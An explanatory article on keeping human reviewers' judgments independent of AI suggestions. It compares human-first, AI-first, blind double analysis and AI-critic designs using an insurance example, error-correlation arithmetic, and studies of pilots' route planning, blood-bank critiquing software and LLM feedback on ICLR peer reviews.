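# Keeping human reviewers independent of AI suggestions: human-first, AI-first, blind double analysis and AI as critic

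## The four designs, and how a reviewer's independence is measured

In human review of AI output, a person checks an AI system's answer before it is used. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has also read, or a programmer approves code that a model wrote. How many of the AI's mistakes the reviewer catches depends on her skill, how much time she has, and whether she makes up her mind before or after she sees the AI's answer. The timing is much easier to change than the other two. A judgment is independent if someone forms it from the evidence before seeing the other party's answer. The four common ways to arrange the work of the person and the AI protect that independence to very different degrees.

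### One insurance claim, handled four ways

In a hypothetical case, a household insurer receives a claim for a flooded kitchen. A reviewer has to decide how much to pay, using photographs, a plumber's report, an invoice and the policy. Working alone, the reviewer would settle on $800, but an AI system given the same file arrives at $1,200.

Under the human-first design, the reviewer sees the evidence in the file but no AI answer. She enters $800, and the system stores it before showing her the AI's $1,200, perhaps with reasons. She can then keep her figure, take the AI's or settle on another, say $1,000. The AI has access to the file but not to her work. The insurer then has two figures from her, one from before she saw the AI's advice and one from after.

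The AI-first design skips the opening step. The file opens with $1,200 already in the payment box, and the reviewer sees that number while she studies the photographs. She then confirms it or types over it. Agreeing is quick because it takes one click. But nobody learns what she would have written on an empty form, and after a minute or two she probably couldn't tell them.

In blind double analysis, the reviewer and the AI each work through the whole file without seeing the other's figure. A program then compares the two figures. The insurer might pay the average if they are within $50 of each other and send all other claims to a senior adjuster for arbitration. Here the figures are $800 and $1,200, so the claim goes to the adjuster. She may see both figures or start from the evidence alone. This choice matters because an adjuster who knows which figure came from the AI is open to the same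 influences as any other reviewer.

An AI critic reviews an existing answer. The reviewer writes down $800 with a line of reasoning for each deduction. The AI reads the file and her reasoning and points out that she seems to have subtracted the policy's deductible twice. It does not suggest $1,200. She checks the policy and, if she agrees, corrects her own figure. In this design, the reviewer answers before seeing any AI output, but the AI sees her answer before it responds. A critic can also review another AI's answer, and a person then judges both the answer and the criticism.

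The kitchen file is a little too convenient as an example, because it exists whether or not an AI has read it. A program that a model wrote, or a chatbot's reply, is itself the AI's answer, so a reviewer can form a view before seeing that answer only by doing the whole task herself. A designer can still withhold any further opinion about the answer, such as a score or a second model's verdict.

### Automation bias and anchoring

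Two separate effects pull a reviewer towards an answer she has already seen. One is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Psychologists call following wrong advice an error of commission. A reviewer makes this error if she follows the AI's advice to pay $1,200 on a claim worth $800, even with the evidence in front of her. Missing an unflagged problem is an error of omission, which she makes if she never looks at a forged invoice because the AI did not flag it.

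In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both kinds and on complacency, the habit of not checking a machine that has been reliable so far. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, when people had several things to do at once and their manual tasks competed with the automated one for attention. In one of the experiments they cover, pilots in a simulator received a false automated alert to shut off an engine. All of them shut it off, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced the power to idle. Adding a second crew member did not help, since two people who look at the same display do not judge independently.

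Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees or gives on their final answer, and it does not require any trust in the source. In the standard demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65, although the number plainly had nothing to do with the United Nations.

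A warning that the AI makes mistakes might reduce automation bias, but there is less reason to expect it to do much about anchoring, which occurs even when everyone knows the number is worthless. A person's own first answer can also be an anchor. A reviewer who has typed $800 may stick to it when the AI's $1,200 is right, so human-first protects against one anchor but creates another.

### What independence is worth, in numbers

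Now suppose the insurer only has to decide whether to pay or refuse each claim, and the AI gets 10% of claims wrong, or 100 in 1,000. A reviewer who works unaided and misses 20% of those errors lets 20 through, which is 2% of all claims. If seeing the AI's answer first raises her miss rate to 60%, she lets 60 through, or 6% of all claims. Three times as many of the AI's mistakes then reach customers, even though the AI's accuracy and the reviewer's skill are unchanged.

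The figure of 2% comes from multiplying 10% by 20%, and the multiplication is legitimate only if the reviewer is no more likely to go wrong on the claims where the AI goes wrong than on any others. The general case needs one more quantity. Let a be the AI's error rate, b the reviewer's, and r the correlation between their errors. Then

P(both wrong) = ab + r·√(a(1−a)·b(1−b))

The formula comes from scoring each claim 1 if the AI is wrong on it and 0 otherwise, then doing the same for the reviewer. The AI's scores have average a and standard deviation √(a(1−a)), and the reviewer's have average b and standard deviation √(b(1−b)). The covariance of the two sets of scores is the probability that both are wrong, minus ab. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so multiplying out gives the formula.

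With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the square root is 0.12. If r is zero, both are wrong on 2% of claims, as before. If r is 0.3, the second term adds 3.6 percentage points, for a total of 5.6%. The reviewer then misses 56% of the AI's errors, although her overall error rate has not changed. At r = 0.67, the highest value these two error rates allow, she misses all of them.

So a fairly modest correlation does almost as much damage as showing the AI's answer did in the AI-first example, and it can arise between judges who have never seen each other's answers. For example, a blurred photograph may mislead both. Blind double analysis removes the correlation that comes from exposure but not the correlation that comes from shared difficulty, which depends on whether people and machines find the same cases hard. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes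 the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", meaning strong on some difficult tasks and weak on others that look simpler. Where this holds, some of the AI's errors should fall on cases that a person finds easy, which keeps r low and makes an independent look at the evidence more valuable. This is only a tendency, so r for any given job has to be measured on cases with known answers.

The calculations so far count the AI errors that the reviewer misses but not the right answers she overturns, which makes independent review look better than it is. The table below includes both and is based on three assumptions. An unaided reviewer is wrong on 20% of claims, whether or not the AI is right. A reviewer who sees the AI's answer misses 60% of its errors but overturns only 2% of its right answers. An arbiter decides 90% of disputed claims correctly. All the figures are invented.

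| Who decides | AI errors that stand | Right AI answers overturned | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The reviewer alone, unaided | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| The reviewer, AI-first | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Blind double analysis with arbitration | 28 | 18 | 46 |

The fully independent reviewer who makes the final decision does worst, with twice as many wrong decisions as the AI alone. This is the serious objection to keeping people independent of a more accurate machine, and the dangers of automation bias don't remove it. Her independent judgment helps only when someone resolves the disagreements well. In the last row that takes 260 arbitrations per 1,000 claims, which an insurer may not want to pay for. The advantage also shrinks if r rises from 0 to 0.3, when the same arrangement produces about 75 wrong decisions, hardly fewer than AI-first with its single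 reader.

Adding up wrong decisions counts them all as equally serious. An organisation that considers one kind of AI error far worse than a wrongly refused claim could reasonably prefer a row with a higher total.

### The measures

The simplest measure to collect is how often the reviewer agrees with the AI, but it is nearly useless on its own. A reviewer who agrees on 900 of 1,000 claims may have accepted all 900 right answers and rejected all 100 wrong ones, or she may have accepted 90% of each. Researchers therefore measure agreement separately for right and wrong answers, which distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) from under-reliance (rejecting right ones). The AI-first reviewer in the table agrees with 98% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

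Even the 60% includes cases where the reviewer would have made the same mistake as the AI unaided, which is true of 20% of those claims. Displaying the AI's answer therefore has an effect of 40 percentage points, which an experimenter can find only by having people judge comparable cases without the AI.

Human-first supplies that comparison for every case, because it records the person's first answer. It also gives the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the person adopts the AI's answer. This rate also needs to be split by whether the AI was right. In the running example, the reviewer and the AI disagree on 260 claims, and the AI is right on 180 of them. Suppose that after seeing the AI's answers, she switches on 150 of those 180 claims and on 40 of the other 80. She then switches on 83% of the claims where the AI is right and 50% of those where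 it is wrong, so she has some ability to tell good advice from bad. Her overall switch rate of 73% hides this difference and might look like deference. She finishes with 90 wrong decisions, which is fewer than she or the AI would make alone but, on these made-up figures, slightly more than with AI-first.

For answers that are quantities, the corresponding measure is the weight of advice, the distance a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance available:

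weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A reviewer who changes her estimate from $800 to $1,000 after seeing advice of $1,200 has moved $200 out of a possible $400, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when her first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator, the distance between the two, is then zero.

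Weight of advice also cannot be calculated when the reviewer gives no first answer. Imagine an AI-first reviewer who sees $1,200 and pays $1,000. If she would have said $800 unaided, her weight of advice is 0.5. If she would have said $900, it is 0.33, and if she would have said $1,000, it is zero and the AI had no effect on her. An experimenter cannot tell from her final figure which of these is true. Asking a separate group to value the same claims without the AI, and comparing the averages, gives the typical influence of the display on a group, but not the weight that any one reviewer gave to the advice on any one claim.

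A reviewer can be right to give the AI's estimate a high weight. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the expected squared error is lowest when the weight on the AI's estimate equals the variance of the reviewer's errors divided by the sum of the two variances. When the reviewer's typical error is twice the AI's, that weight is 4/5, so a reviewer who averages the two estimates equally relies too little on the AI.

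The agreement count, the overall switch rate and the weight of advice require only the person's and the AI's answers. Splitting agreement or switches by whether the AI was right also requires the correct answers, which nobody knows in daily work. The usual solution is to seed errors. The organisation places known faults among the ordinary cases, for instance by deliberately altering the AI's figure on some claims, and counts how many the reviewers catch. This method works under any of the four designs, but invented faults may be cruder than the ones an AI produces, and reviewers who recognise the planted cases will be vigilant only on those. Small samples also make the detection rate imprecise. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 seeded errors has a detection rate of 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 94%.

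Independence of the first judgment and independence of the final decision are separate properties, and review processes called "independent" often have only one of them. Human-first review makes the first judgment independent, then deliberately exposes the final decision to the AI. The AI critic design does the same, but the critic influences the decision by directing the reviewer's attention, so what it doesn't flag also has an effect. Blind double analysis keeps both readers' answers independent, but an arbiter who may have seen everything decides disputed claims. AI-first review protects neither the first judgment nor the final decision. An insurer might sensibly want an independent first judgment even if its reviewers nearly always follow the AI in the end, because without one it cannot tell how much they contribute.

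The reviewer's answer can also influence the AI. If the AI receives the reviewer's answer of $800 along with the file, its own answer may move towards $800, as language models' answers have moved towards physicians' diagnoses. Its agreement is then very weak evidence that $800 is correct. A human-first procedure therefore has to keep the reviewer's answer out of the AI's input, for the same reason that it keeps the AI's answer off the reviewer's screen.

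### Origins in the study of automation

These questions predate current AI and come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, especially in cockpits. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the field its common vocabulary. It divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate the four to different degrees. An insurer's software might gather all the documents, summarise some of them, and leave the decision to a person.

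The range for decisions has ten levels, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank first drew up in the 1970s. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At higher levels it lists the options, narrows them to a few or suggests a single one. Above that it acts if the person approves, then acts unless the person objects within a set time, and at the top it acts without consulting anyone. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed choosing a level mainly by how it affects human performance, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They reasoned that automation changes what people do and does not just replace it.

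The scale does not account for when in a case the computer makes its suggestion. A computer that suggests one option is at the same level whether the person sees the suggestion before or after making a judgment, so human-first and AI-first designs can share a level. An experiment in the 1990s varied when and how airline pilots received the computer's suggestion. Another line of research varied whether the person or the computer did the task from one period to the next.

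This second approach is adaptive automation, in which tasks move between person and machine during the work, whereas in static automation the designer fixes the division in advance. By 1993 the US Navy had a research programme on adaptive automation, and Morrison (1993) drew up interim guidelines for it in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*. One hope was that periods of manual control would restore the attention people lose when they monitor a machine.

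Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. Participants in a flight simulation did three tasks at once, over three 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target aligned and managed the fuel by hand, while watching for failures in the automated system that managed the engines. The failures were in effect seeded errors, and the main measure was the share of them that participants detected.

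All groups monitored the automation poorly for the first 40 minutes. In the middle of the second session, the experimenters gave one group manual control of the engine task for 10 minutes, regardless of their scores, which they called model-based allocation. In a performance-based group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen below a set criterion took over the task. Control groups stayed with the automation throughout. After the manual period, both adaptive groups detected significantly more failures in the remaining blocks, although the automation was running the engine task again as before.

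The model-based result is more convincing than the performance-based one. People selected for a poor score tend to do better next time regardless of what happens in between, which could explain some of the gain in the performance-based group but not in the model-based group, where everyone took over. For reviewers, the experiment suggests alternating AI-first work with batches that the person does alone. It does not test the order of judgments within a single case.

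Later attempts to build on it have gone less well. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Brian Hilburn, in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), put 24 pilots through a 60-minute simulation with a busy beginning, a quiet middle and a busy end. One group of eight had help with altitude control in the busy phases and took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the quiet one. A second group had the same two interventions at the wrong times, and a third had neither. The well-timed group detected far more engine failures, and its advantage lasted into the final phase. The badly timed group did no better than the group with no intervention. However, the design cannot show whether the well-timed manual period had a lasting effect, because those pilots were also getting help with altitude in the final phase, which left them more attention for the engines.

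Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested shorter and more frequent periods of manual control. Half of the 54 students took over the monitoring task from the automation for five minutes at a time, at intervals of about 20 minutes, over four sessions. They caught more malfunctions, and caught them faster, while they had manual control, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed.

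Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) then repeated the 1996 procedure in *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, using both the original simulation software and its successor, on cathode-ray and flat screens. Four groups got a manual period halfway through and a fifth did not. With 60 participants, the manual period had no significant effect, but monitoring differed significantly between the two versions of the software. A null result from groups this small cannot rule out a real benefit, but it suggests that any benefit is either modest or sensitive to display details that nobody had thought important. Mustapha Mouloua co-authored both the 1996 and 2013 studies and supervised Jones's dissertation, so the null result did not come from rivals sceptical of the original finding.

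Manual periods do seem to change where people look. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues had participants monitor automation of four different reliabilities for 90 minutes while doing two other tasks. Participants without manual periods looked at the automation less and less when it never failed, and more and more when it always failed. Planned manual periods greatly reduced both trends. Among participants without manual periods, the more people trusted the automation, the less they looked at it. A reviewer who has stopped looking can't notice when the automation becomes less reliable, though looking less is sensible if it never fails.

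## Airline pilots: a computer that suggests a route at once, on request, or not at all

Airliners rarely fly exactly their planned route. When storms grow or winds change, the crew has to find a new route in the air, balancing safety against fuel, time and passenger comfort. By the early 1990s software could search for such routes, but it was brittle, meaning it tended to fail in situations its designers had not foreseen. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes the usual protection, which is to leave the final decision to an expert. Whether this works may depend on what the expert sees before deciding.

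Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested this on 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program. After about an hour and a half of training, each pilot replanned four flights around storms while thinking aloud.

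All three versions displayed the current weather and a one-hour forecast on a map, and calculated fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes for any route the pilot entered. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the computer proposed no routes. In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both tools, but each case opened with a computer-generated route already on the map, with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation.

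The automatic version is an AI-first design. The on-request version is not quite human-first, because a pilot could ask for a route before thinking about the problem and the program did not record a first answer.

### A harmless case of influence

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of it. In each of the two groups that could get suggestions, nine of ten pilots took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storm. Only two of the ten sketchers, who got no suggestions, drew that route, and six stayed further north. The difference between the groups is significant (p < 0.004), but Layton and colleagues considered all these routes reasonable, so the influence did no harm.

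They trace it to how each version organised the work. Sketchers had to choose their route one leg at a time. At one navigation point they had to either turn towards the destination or carry on past the storm. To decide, they zoomed in and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Sketchers who took the wider route wondered aloud whether the storm might move. Most pilots in the other two groups looked at a finished route on the national map and decided it was fine.

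One pilot in the on-request group had already decided from the radar that he wanted to go north. When the computer's northern route appeared, he said, "That looks like about what I would have in mind," and accepted it. He had chosen the direction independently but apparently hadn't judged how much room to leave. A reviewer who records only a rough first answer could likewise reach an independent view on the main question but still rely on the AI for the details.

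The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertainty, but had not noticed that this applied to Case 1. They admit that, as designers, they overlooked the uncertain forecast much as the pilots in the automatic group did.

### A route between two storms

Case 3 tested what happens when the suggestion is bad. Two minutes after take-off, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced thunderstorms over a wide area. Some reached 43,000 feet, but the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer treated the forecast as certain and, under its default limits, proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, however, and these two might have merged. When a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer proposed a western route, which the researchers considered much better.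 The automatic group saw the eastern route first.

Layton and colleagues chose this case because the computer's suggestion was poor, so it served as a seeded error. It was more realistic than most seeded errors because the weather came from real records and the program's ordinary search produced the bad route.

One of the ten sketchers chose the eastern route, as did three pilots in the on-request group and four in the automatic group. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the experiment, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". This ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one.

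Layton and colleagues give no significance test for this result. A one-sided Fisher test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.15 for the comparison of one pilot with four. If five of these 20 pilots were going to choose the eastern route whichever version they used, random assignment would put at least four of them in the automatic group about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for the share choosing that route run from 0.3% to 45% for the sketchers and from 12% to 74% for the automatic group. With one sketcher still choosing the route, the one-sided p-value would have fallen below 0.05 only if at least six pilots in the automatic group had chosen it. An experiment would need more than 30 pilots per group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 40%.

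The on-request and automatic groups provide the most direct comparison of timing, and their counts are three and four. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that an immediate suggestion leads to worse decisions than one the pilot requests.

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who help plan and amend flights. Drawing on both experiments, Smith and colleagues (1997) conclude that a suggestion early in a person's own evaluation can significantly change how they assess the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor suggestion, they add, can strongly influence the person towards a poor decision. Together the experiments had 57 participants from two professions, which is more convincing than 30 pilots. But both used the same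 software and the same four cases, so the evidence about bad suggestions still comes from a single weather map.

### Why this was not blind acceptance

The table gives the number of pilots out of ten in each group. Sketchers never saw the computer's suggestion, so their figures show how many arrived at the same route or direction unaided.

| | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
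| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: explored more than one kind of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: chose the computer's direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Case 2: explored more than one kind of route | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the computer's poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: explored more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: chose the computer's direction | 5 | 5 | 7 |
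| Case 4: explored more than one kind of route | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group planned more than one kind of route in detail, far more than in the other groups (p < 0.022). Only one pilot did not, so at least three of the four who took the poor route had examined an alternative in detail. An airline that measured careful review by the number of alternatives pilots examined would have rated this group the most careful on the case where it did worst.

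The case of one pilot, whom the paper calls A9, shows how this could happen. Before looking at the weather, he compared the computer's suggested eastern route with the original one on fuel, time and turbulence. He then compared the two on weather and sketched a western route of his own. The forecast for the western route showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected it and took the computer's route. In the debriefing, he said he would prefer the western route.

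C8, a pilot in the on-request group, asked for a suggestion and started from the same eastern route. Like A9, he sketched a western route and found moderate turbulence late in the flight. But he raised the altitude of the affected leg to avoid it, kept comparing routes, and chose a western one, which he expected to adjust as the weather developed. A9 treated the turbulence as a reason to stop, although it was a problem a pilot could work on.

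Several pilots in the automatic group followed A9's pattern. They came up with the western route, rejected it on turbulence alone and, seeing no other plausible option, went back to the computer's suggestion. They showed no sign of asking how reliable the forecast was around the eastern route. The comparison also favored the eastern route from the start, because the computer had selected it for having no predicted turbulence, and any alternative with some turbulence would lose on that criterion. The eastern route's weakness was that the forecast might be wrong, and the pilot had to think of that himself.

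People often reject an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing it as a whole, and they can do this without a computer's suggestion. Amos Tversky described this shortcut in 1972 as elimination by aspects. S6, the one sketcher who chose the eastern route, picked each next point according to which nearby storms it avoided and never compared east with west overall. He also looked at the forecast when choosing his early legs, although the current weather was the relevant display for them. He too said in the debriefing that the western route was clearly preferable.

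The suggestion mattered because it gave pilots a complete route to fall back on once they had rejected their own. Unlike people who anchor on a number, these pilots adopted the suggestion whole. Layton and colleagues reasonably call over-reliance a shallow explanation for what they saw. The four pilots did over-rely on the computer, but the term only describes the outcome and gives a designer little idea of what to change.

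Dispatchers who get suggestions in their daily work don't accept them automatically either. In a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, they accepted 32% of the suggestions from a program called Flyways, Aerospace America reported. But an overall agreement rate doesn't show whether they accepted the right ones.

### What pilots missed without suggestions

In Case 2, the sketchers, who worked alone, chose the worse route more often than the other pilots. A flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, could pass north or south of a line of storms. South looked easier because the storm on that side was smaller, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. All ten pilots in the automatic group and nine in the on-request group went north (p < 0.044).

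Three of the sketchers had not opened the wind display and so did not realise that the southern route had strong headwinds. That cannot be the whole explanation, because eight of the ten sketchers had worked out routes in both directions, including at least two of the four who went south. The on-request group did better, but not by being more thorough, since only three of its ten pilots looked at the winds. Not checking the winds did them less harm because the computer offered a good route.

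Sketching was also laborious in Case 3. Two pilots each made six attempts before settling on a route, and another drew one around the eastern side of the storms that used 24% more fuel than the more reasonable western route. That pilot was counted as one of the nine sketchers who avoided the computer's poor suggestion, so comparing how many pilots in each group accepted it (one, three and four) makes sketching look better than it was.

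These losses differ in kind from the risk of flying between two severe storms, and the experiment can't show how to weigh one against the other. It also can't show how often each arises, because the researchers made one suggestion in four bad to study the effect. An airline probably wouldn't keep software that failed so often. If bad suggestions are rare, pilots who see suggestions could save fuel on most flights and still make worse decisions on the few where the computer fails.

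In Case 4, on a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans, the computer suggested passing north of an isolated storm that was drifting north-east. For safety, ten of the 30 pilots chose a southern route instead, which took three minutes longer and used about 2% more fuel. The automatic group took the northern route somewhat more often than the others, but the difference was not significant. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say which choice was right.

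### The design recommendations

Layton and colleagues recommended that designers work out in detail how a display will affect a person's reasoning in particular scenarios and then test it with users, because the researchers' own general predictions had missed the effect in Case 1. They did not conclude that pilots should do more of the planning by hand. They thought it too simple to say that people will catch errors if they are kept involved, since one sketcher had come up with the poor route without help.

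The researchers' main proposal was that the computer offer the best route of each kind, for example one north and one south of a storm, and let the pilot choose. The pilot would then have to look at the weather to decide, and might ask what happens if the forecast is wrong. Alternatively, the computer could dim every airway with more than light turbulence and let the pilot build a route from the rest. The researchers offered both ideas as speculation, and warned that pilots might fixate on the computer's options and miss a better one. For that reason, and because pilots disagreed in Case 4, the researchers wanted people to keep the tools to draw their own routes.

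The researchers also recommended that designers show fewer kinds of data on the screen, combine those relevant to the same decision, and make it obvious whether a map shows current or forecast weather. Some pilots could not read the wind's strength or direction from the charts, so making wind data available was not enough. The researchers also suggested that flight crews and dispatchers review each other's proposed routes.

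The researchers suggested alerting the pilot when a route passes too close to a developing problem. Such an alert would act as a critic, like the program the same research group built for blood banks. They did not propose holding back the computer's route until the pilot had drawn one.

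## Blood-bank technologists and conference reviewers: a computer that criticises the person's work

Philip Smith, one of the researchers behind the flight-planning experiment, also led a project at Ohio State University that built software for hospital blood banks. The technologist solves the case herself, and the program comments only when it finds a fault in her work. She therefore has no computer answer to fall back on, unlike the pilots in the automatic group, who started each case with a finished route from the computer. Some of those pilots fell back on that route when their own plan ran into difficulty.

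### How a critiquing system works

An expert system, the rule-based kind of AI common in the 1980s, takes a description of a problem and returns a solution. A critiquing system, or critic, takes the problem and the user's solution, and returns the faults it detects in that solution. The main argument for including the user's solution, from Irandoust's *Critiquing systems for decision support* (2006), is that the user of an expert system has to accept or reject a solution she had no part in working out and may not fully understand.

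Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, describe how the more sophisticated critics work. The program solves selected parts of the problem, compares its results with the user's and identifies the differences. It then selects which differences to raise, and words its comments to disturb the user's solution as little as possible. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, calls this the differential approach. In the alternative, the analytical approach, the program evaluates aspects of the user's proposal without comparing it to a standard solution. For the flooded kitchen, a differential critic would calculate its own figure of $1,200 and look for the source of the gap between that and the reviewer's figure, while an analytical critic might only check that the reviewer had subtracted the deductible once. The differential critic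 doesn't show its answer, but a user who gets enough comments may be able to guess it.

Critics also differ in when they comment. An incremental critic comments during the work, and a batch critic comments only on the finished solution. Silverman and Wenig's example of a batch critic is the spell-checker of the time, which a writer ran on a completed document. A word processor that underlines mistakes as the writer types is incremental. With a batch critic, the person completes a first answer without help. An incremental critic can catch an early mistake before she builds on it, but her steps after its first comment are no longer independent.

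Perry Miller's book *Expert Critiquing Systems* (1986) brought the idea to a wider audience, mainly through medical applications. Hagglund recounts that researchers working on medical advice programs had already found they needed a way to resolve conflicts between the program and a reasonably competent user with her own preferences. Other groups built critics for circuit designs and computer code. A critic is usually harder to build than an expert system for the same task, because it has to assess many different proposals. But it can be useful with only partial knowledge of a field, while an expert system has to be nearly complete before anyone can use it.

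### Finding the antibodies in a patient's blood

Before a transfusion, a technologist checks the patient's blood for antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. *Computers to aid blood typing* reports that more than 400 such antibodies are possible besides those for the familiar blood groups, although fewer than one person in ten has an unusual one. If the technologist misses or misidentifies an antibody, the patient may receive blood that triggers a rejection response.

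The technologist cannot see the antibodies directly, so she mixes the patient's serum with a panel of test cells. Each cell carries a known set of antigens, the surface molecules that antibodies attach to. If a cell carrying a certain antigen does not react, the patient probably has no antibody against that antigen, and she can rule that antibody out. She continues until the remaining antibodies explain all the reactions.

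Some of these inferences are unsafe. A cell with only one copy of the gene for the s antigen may react weakly or not at all, even when the patient has the antibody to it. Treating cells with enzymes makes some antibodies easier to find but stops others from reacting. A technologist who rules out an antibody on such evidence may then use the remaining ones to construct a neat but wrong explanation.

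*The use of computers in teaching clinical laboratory science* (Miller, Smith and colleagues, 1993) describes how the Ohio State group's teaching program for this task detected such mistakes. Students marked each antibody on the screen as ruled out, unlikely, possible, likely or confirmed, which gave the program intermediate conclusions to check. A student who ruled out the antibody against s using a one-copy cell immediately got a message explaining the risk. When a student gave a final answer, the program checked how common that answer was in the population and how probable the test results would be if it were right. The program also included cases that had led practising technologists to implausible answers, which one expert called "unicorns".

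The Antibody Identification Assistant, or AIDA, applied the same approach to the work of practising technologists. It checked for four kinds of error: ruling out an antibody wrongly, failing to rule one out when the evidence allowed it, stopping without enough converging evidence, and reaching a conclusion that was implausible given the data. As an incremental critic, it could comment on a faulty step before the technologist reached a diagnosis.

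In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested the system on four cases with two groups of technologists, one with the critic and a control group with no decision support. The group with the critic had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate across the four cases (p < 0.000005). In a fuller account from 1999, the researchers reported that this group made no misdiagnoses on three of the cases. On the fourth, for which AIDA's knowledge was not fully adequate, the critic reduced misdiagnoses by 31%.

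The first three cases are good evidence that the critic prevents errors but weak evidence about independence, because a technologist who obeyed every comment without thinking would have done equally well on them. The fourth case is a better test, since obeying an inadequate program could have led her to a wrong answer. In 1995, Guerlain and colleagues described the improvement on that case only as a trend, so it may have been due to chance. As in the flight-planning study, the evidence about what people do when the program is inadequate comes from a single case.

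Their explanation is that someone doing the task herself has a basis for judging the computer's reasoning, because she knows which cells she used and why, and can see whether a comment applies. That is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate this effect. AIDA could catch some ordinary slips in the fourth case, which could have lowered the error rate even if the technologists had accepted every comment uncritically.

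### The same task with an assistant

The Ohio State group compared the two roles more directly in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. One design, the assistant, completed subtasks when the technologist asked. The other, the critic, left the analysis to her and criticised it as she worked. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1996), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, report that technologists made 29% more errors with the assistant than with the critic.

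The assistant resembles the on-request version of the flight-planning software, since the technologist decided when to use it. But when she asked the computer to do a subtask, she no longer had to work through that part of the evidence. If the computer wrongly ruled out an antibody, she would have to notice an error in a step she had not done. With the critic, she had done the step herself and was more likely to know what it depended on.

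The 29% is the difference between the two designs. The study had no third group working unaided, so it can't show how much of that difference comes from errors the assistant caused and how much from errors the critic caught. This hardly matters to a blood bank choosing between the two, because the critic did better either way. It matters more for the claim that automation itself damages judgment, and a pilot study of 32 people is fairly weak support for that claim. The result also doesn't show that a critic would beat a modern assistant that makes far fewer mistakes.

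### AI comments on peer reviews

Nearly thirty years later, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference, tried a computer critic on a much larger scale. It received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting and assigned each to about four reviewers. Each reviewer summarises the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, asks the authors questions and gives scores. Authors often complain that reviews are vague, for example calling a paper "not novel" without explaining why.

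Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, built a program that checked peer reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two language models separately read the paper and the review and drafted comments. A third merged the drafts, a fourth removed inaccurate or nitpicking comments, and a fifth formatted what remained. The comments had to pass automated tests before the reviewer could see them.

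The program was a batch critic that posted its comments beneath a review about an hour after the reviewer submitted it. Only she and the conference's programme chairs could see the comments, and she could revise her review or ignore them. The program did not receive her scores and was not instructed to judge the paper or suggest new criticisms.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. In the first, no reviews were eligible for comments; in the second, half were; in the third, all were. This made 22,467 reviews eligible and left 22,364 as controls. The program posted comments on 18,946 of the eligible reviews, usually three or four each, for about 50 cents per review.

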